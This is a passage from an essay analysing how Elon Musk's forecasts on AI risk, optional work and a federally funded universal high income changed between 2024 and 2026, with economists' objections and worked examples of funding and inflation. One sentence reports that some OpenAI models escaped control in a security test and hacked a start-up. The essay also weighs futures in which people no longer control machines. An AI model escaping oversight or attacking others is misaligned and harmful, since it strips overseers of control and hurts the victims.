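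If the notes from Paris are right that Musk once wanted regulators, he has become less keen on them. He told Isaacson that governments take too long to set up agencies and write rules. He would rather have the leading companies talk every week and let competitors test each new model for a week before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults. But Musk said his relations with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were too bad for the two to discuss the plan, which is a serious weakness because it depends on the leading companies cooperating.

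### His later estimates of the risk

Musk's estimate of the danger has hardly changed. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance it "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). At the Grok 4 launch he gave no number, but said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

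In July 2026 the editor of *The Economist* asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still 10 to 20%, and he did not dispute the figure. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that she then asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding. He said yes, explaining that he could not stop AI and could only try to improve the odds. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped control in a security test and hacked a start-up.

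In September Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk had given him the same range for the chance of humanity's destruction, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), though this account is second-hand. Musk gave no figure in his latest statement, on 1 December 2026, when he told *Tablet* magazine that the chance of a rogue superintelligence killing all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

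These numbers do not all measure the same thing, since AI could "go bad" without killing everybody. Musk has not explained how he arrived at them, and because his range has not changed in more than two years of rapid progress, it looks as if he repeats it out of habit. His comments about control in the *Economist* interview are more informative. He expected AI to overtake human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that people would still be in charge in ten. If so, most of his 80 or 90% chance of a good outcome consists of futures in which people no longer control the machines but the machines still treat them well. He expects this mainly because of the argument about curiosity, which is the weakest part of his case.

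## How the prediction changed from 2024 to 2026, and what economists answered

In Paris, Musk did not say when work would stop being necessary or who would pay a universal high income. Over the next two years he named a date and a payer, and began to predict that money would stop mattering. These additions make his view easier to test, but they are hard to reconcile with each other.

### Dates, cheques and the end of money

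A month after Paris, in Cannes, Musk warned again of a crisis of meaning. In November 2025 he gave a timeframe, telling the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables at home, which some people do even though buying them is easier. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes his guess that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", provided AI and robotics kept improving. *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI and robotics were the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living.

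Musk named the federal government as the payer on 17 April 2026, in the post on X that called for federal cheques. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes his assurance that the cheques would not cause inflation, because output would grow far more than the money supply. Within days he was arguing that the government had to issue the money. *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026) reprints a headline in which he says that if robots raise output, "you must issue dollars to people" or there will be "massive disinflation". Disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, but his argument is about deflation, when they fall, and he used that word elsewhere. He had first proposed the cheques as relief for the unemployed, and now he also proposed them as a remedy for falling prices. "We're basically just issuing money to people," he said in a clip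 quoted in *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis posted another clip on 11 June, the day before SpaceX's stock-market debut made Musk the world's first trillionaire. In the clip, Musk said robots would make so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). When Diamandis asked whether money was losing its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much."

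In July he told the editor of *The Economist* that work would be optional and that "money won't matter in 2036". According to a machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, the editor doubted that the people who had bought his shares agreed, and he conceded that everyone would need money until then. He also allowed that a world war or a pandemic could derail the forecast. Eight months earlier he had said "if you go out long enough" instead of naming a year, and 2036 is near the early end of the range he had given for optional work.

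### Why plenty does not pay anyone

The forecast leaves out how income would reach people who no longer earn wages, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and the owners of land and companies receive 40. Full automation then raises output to 300 and cuts wages to zero, so all 300 units go to the owners. Paying everyone twice the old average wage income would take 120 units, or 40% of output, and someone would have to transfer that amount from the owners. The owners would still keep 180, more than four times what they had before.

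So Musk is right that a high income for all could be affordable. Everybody in the example could end up better off, including the owners. But having the robots does not make the transfer happen, and cheap goods cannot replace it, because a person with no income cannot buy anything that has a price. The owners might prefer to use the robots for their own projects, such as building rockets. Some former workers could live on savings, shares or a house, but those who most needed the money would have the least of these.

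Vinod Khosla, an investor as hopeful as Musk about what AI can produce, publicly made the same objection. He replied that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In a 2024 essay, Khosla had warned that a small elite might thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and he favours a universal basic income to prevent this.

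*The Economist*'s editor asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or keep them and sell what they made. If millions of people owned robots, the income from them would be spread widely, but if Tesla kept them, the income would go to its shareholders. Musk answered that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question of who would own the output. If nobody controls the machines, ownership may not matter much either, and people's incomes would depend on what the machines chose to give them.

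He was more forthcoming about tax. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he thought large-scale redistribution might be needed and said he was fine to pay "trillions in tax". This was a change from London in 2023, when he had spoken as if the income came with the technology. He could not yet have paid trillions, since he had been a trillionaire only briefly, in June. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, fears that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk's statement answers that fear at least in his own case, but his willingness is little evidence of what other billionaires would accept, and he would owe nothing until a legislature passed the tax.

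### Could a government just issue the money?

In the same interview, Musk suggested that instead of levying the tax, governments should simply "issue people cheques". The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explains the reasoning. Printing money normally raises prices because people have more money to spend on the same goods. If AI greatly increases the supply of goods, the bigger risk is that prices fall, and cheques would keep demand in line with supply.

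This is sound, within limits. Suppose that in the example 100 units of money circulate, people spend each unit once a year, and the average price is 1. If output triples while the money supply stays the same, the average price falls to a third. The government can then print 200 units and hand them out, which only brings the average price back to 1. Those 200 units more than cover a year's payments of 120 without taxing anyone.

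The payments are due again the following year. If output stays at 300, another 120 raises the money supply from 300 to 420, and prices rise by 40%. Prices would hold steady only if output also grew by 40% that year, and by a large amount every year after. Musk may expect such growth, since he told *The Economist* that enough robots would create a "quasi-infinite economy". Under any more modest forecast, new money could pay for the high income during a burst of growth, but taxes or a public share in the profits would have to pay for it afterwards.

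Some goods would stay scarce however fast output grew. Pratyush Rai, head of the start-up Merlin AI, replied to Musk's April post that if everyone got a large cheque, everyone would be "competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". Robots could build more houses, and perhaps teach better lessons, but they could not make more seafront. Equal cheques would push up the price of seafront plots until most people could no longer afford one, even if average prices stayed flat. Rai's objection shows that a universal high income would not buy everything a high income buys today, when few people have one, but it does not show that such an income is impossible.

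It is a better objection to the claim that money will stop mattering. Musk has described wages as a "database for labor allocation", meaning that money directs people to the work that needs doing. If robots did all the work, money would no longer be needed for that. But money also determines who gets the flat with the view, and a society without it would need another method, such as a queue or a lottery. Deflation doesn't make money irrelevant either, because each dollar buys more when prices fall, which gives people more reason to want dollars.

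Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, rejected the whole scheme. He expected AI to create new jobs in the medium term, doubted that output would outrun demand, and said the policy would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Bankruptcy is probably the wrong word, since a government that issues its own currency can always print more of it. The real danger is the one Sanyal raised about output. A government could send cheques next month, but the goods they are meant to buy might arrive ten years late, and until then the payments would cause inflation. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a basic income, was more supportive. He thought it clear that AI would end up funding a universal income and wanted that to happen as soon as possible.

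In October 2026 Musk told Isaacson that AI and robots were "the only way" to solve America's national debt (Stan 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of deflation, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars. If output tripled while prices fell by two-thirds, national income in dollars would stay the same, and so would the debt relative to income. Growth would reduce that ratio only if the government kept prices from falling. To pay off any of the debt, the government would also have to tax the owners of the AI and robots, because there would be no wages left to tax.

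### How soon, and who would vote for it

The economists Fortune consulted in November 2025 partly agreed with Musk. Marinescu accepts that work will eventually be fully automated but doubts that it will happen in 10 to 20 years. AI is quickly getting cheaper. The expense-management firm Ramp noted in April 2025 that companies were paying $2.50 per million tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), down from $10 a year earlier. But Marinescu said robots are still expensive and highly specialised. Engineers have been improving machines since the industrial revolution, and advances tend to get harder as a technology ages.

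Tesla's experience so far supports Marinescu, although a defender of Musk could reasonably hope that cheap AI might make a general-purpose robot possible by supplying the intelligence the old machines lacked. Musk wants Tesla's Optimus robots to provide 80% of the company's value, but their production has been delayed several times. His earlier timelines are not encouraging either. In Dubai, he predicted that nearly all new cars would be driverless within ten years. That deadline is two months away, and most new cars still need a driver.

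Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, said that even if everyone agreed a basic income was necessary, finding the political will to introduce one would be a separate problem. He also asked whether the prosperity AI created would be inclusive. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia said that people get much of their satisfaction from relationships, most of which currently come from work. A basic income would not replace those relationships. Musk's proposal for federal cheques, five months later, answered Solomon's worry only in part, because it specified who would pay but not how to win the political support needed to introduce them.

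Two of Musk's rivals have said more about where the money would come from. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares and landowners pay a similar tax in cash, with a public fund distributing both to all adult citizens. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models should go to the government for redistribution.

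In the example, Amodei's 3% would raise only 9 of the 120 units needed, even if AI companies took in all 300 units of output. Altman's tax builds up over time. If the companies that paid it earned all the income and citizens never sold their shares, the public would own about 40% of the companies after 20 years, and 40% of 300 is the 120 needed. Many people would sell, and the companies would fight the tax. But unlike Musk's cheques, it would give the public a share of ownership.

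Altman's present view is less clear. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* says he recently supported a basic income, or a "Universal Basic Compute" that would give people a share of computing power, but Rogelberg reports that he has turned away from basic income towards "collective ownership". These positions may be similar, since a share of computing power is also something to own. In Britain the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has suggested a tax on technology companies to fund a basic income. Marinescu thinks such a tax would also slow the adoption of AI and give workers time to find other jobs. Slower adoption would be a drawback for Musk, whose prediction depends on output growing very fast.

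### The White House version

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch marking an AI accord between President Trump and technology executives, Musk spoke to reporters for about a minute and a half (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). He again called an "age of abundance" with a universal high income the most likely outcome, and said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than they get now. In *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a journalist called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." The journalist was presumably thinking of the many Americans who depend on an employer's insurance to pay for health care. Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," and did not mention his proposal for federal cheques.

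Kanchwala, in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, paraphrases Musk as saying that jobs would evolve rather than disappear, but the words she quotes don't go that far. His example was a job that did disappear. People once filled whole buildings doing calculations by hand, when "being a computer used to be a job".

So he did not contradict what he said in Paris, since jobs can change for years before they become optional, and he promised the same high income in the same minute. But the comparison fits his prediction poorly. When digital machines took over the calculations, people could move to work that the machines could not do. In the future Musk describes there is no such work, which is why everyone would need a universal high income. He may have chosen the gentler comparison because he was standing beside the president five weeks before the midterm elections. But he had not given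 up the larger claim. The day before, Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, had reported him advising young people to study arts, sciences and engineering so they would know what to ask of the robots.

### What the figures for jobs and output can show

Musk also cited Trump's statement that unemployment had not risen. Research by the Yale Budget Lab up to late 2025 likewise found no "discernible disruption" in the broader US labour market in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. But an average can hide losses in particular places. Early in 2026 Morgan Stanley reported that AI-related cuts were hitting Britain hardest, with net job losses of 8% over 12 months. That figure presumably describes the companies the bank studied, since losing 8% of all British jobs would have been a slump. Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts in the same week, on top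 of 14,000 the previous October, but had said the cuts were not about AI.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is far less hopeful than Musk about how much AI will raise output. He expects it to add only about 1% to the economy by 2035, according to Kanchwala, but he first published that estimate in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

None of this refutes a claim about the long term. Companies may take years to reorganise around a new technology, and machines that do half of a job can leave employment unchanged until they do the rest. For the same reasons, low unemployment in 2026 isn't evidence that workers will be safe later. Musk was wrong to offer it as reassurance if he believes his own forecast.

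Economic growth will be a better test of his dates. For output to triple by 2036, as in the example, the economy would have to grow nearly 12% a year from now on, and Musk expects much more than a tripling. If growth is still ordinary in 2030, the economy would have to triple in six years, growing about 20% a year. Even growth that fast would not show that everyone was getting a share, which could only be judged by looking at what people without jobs were living on.
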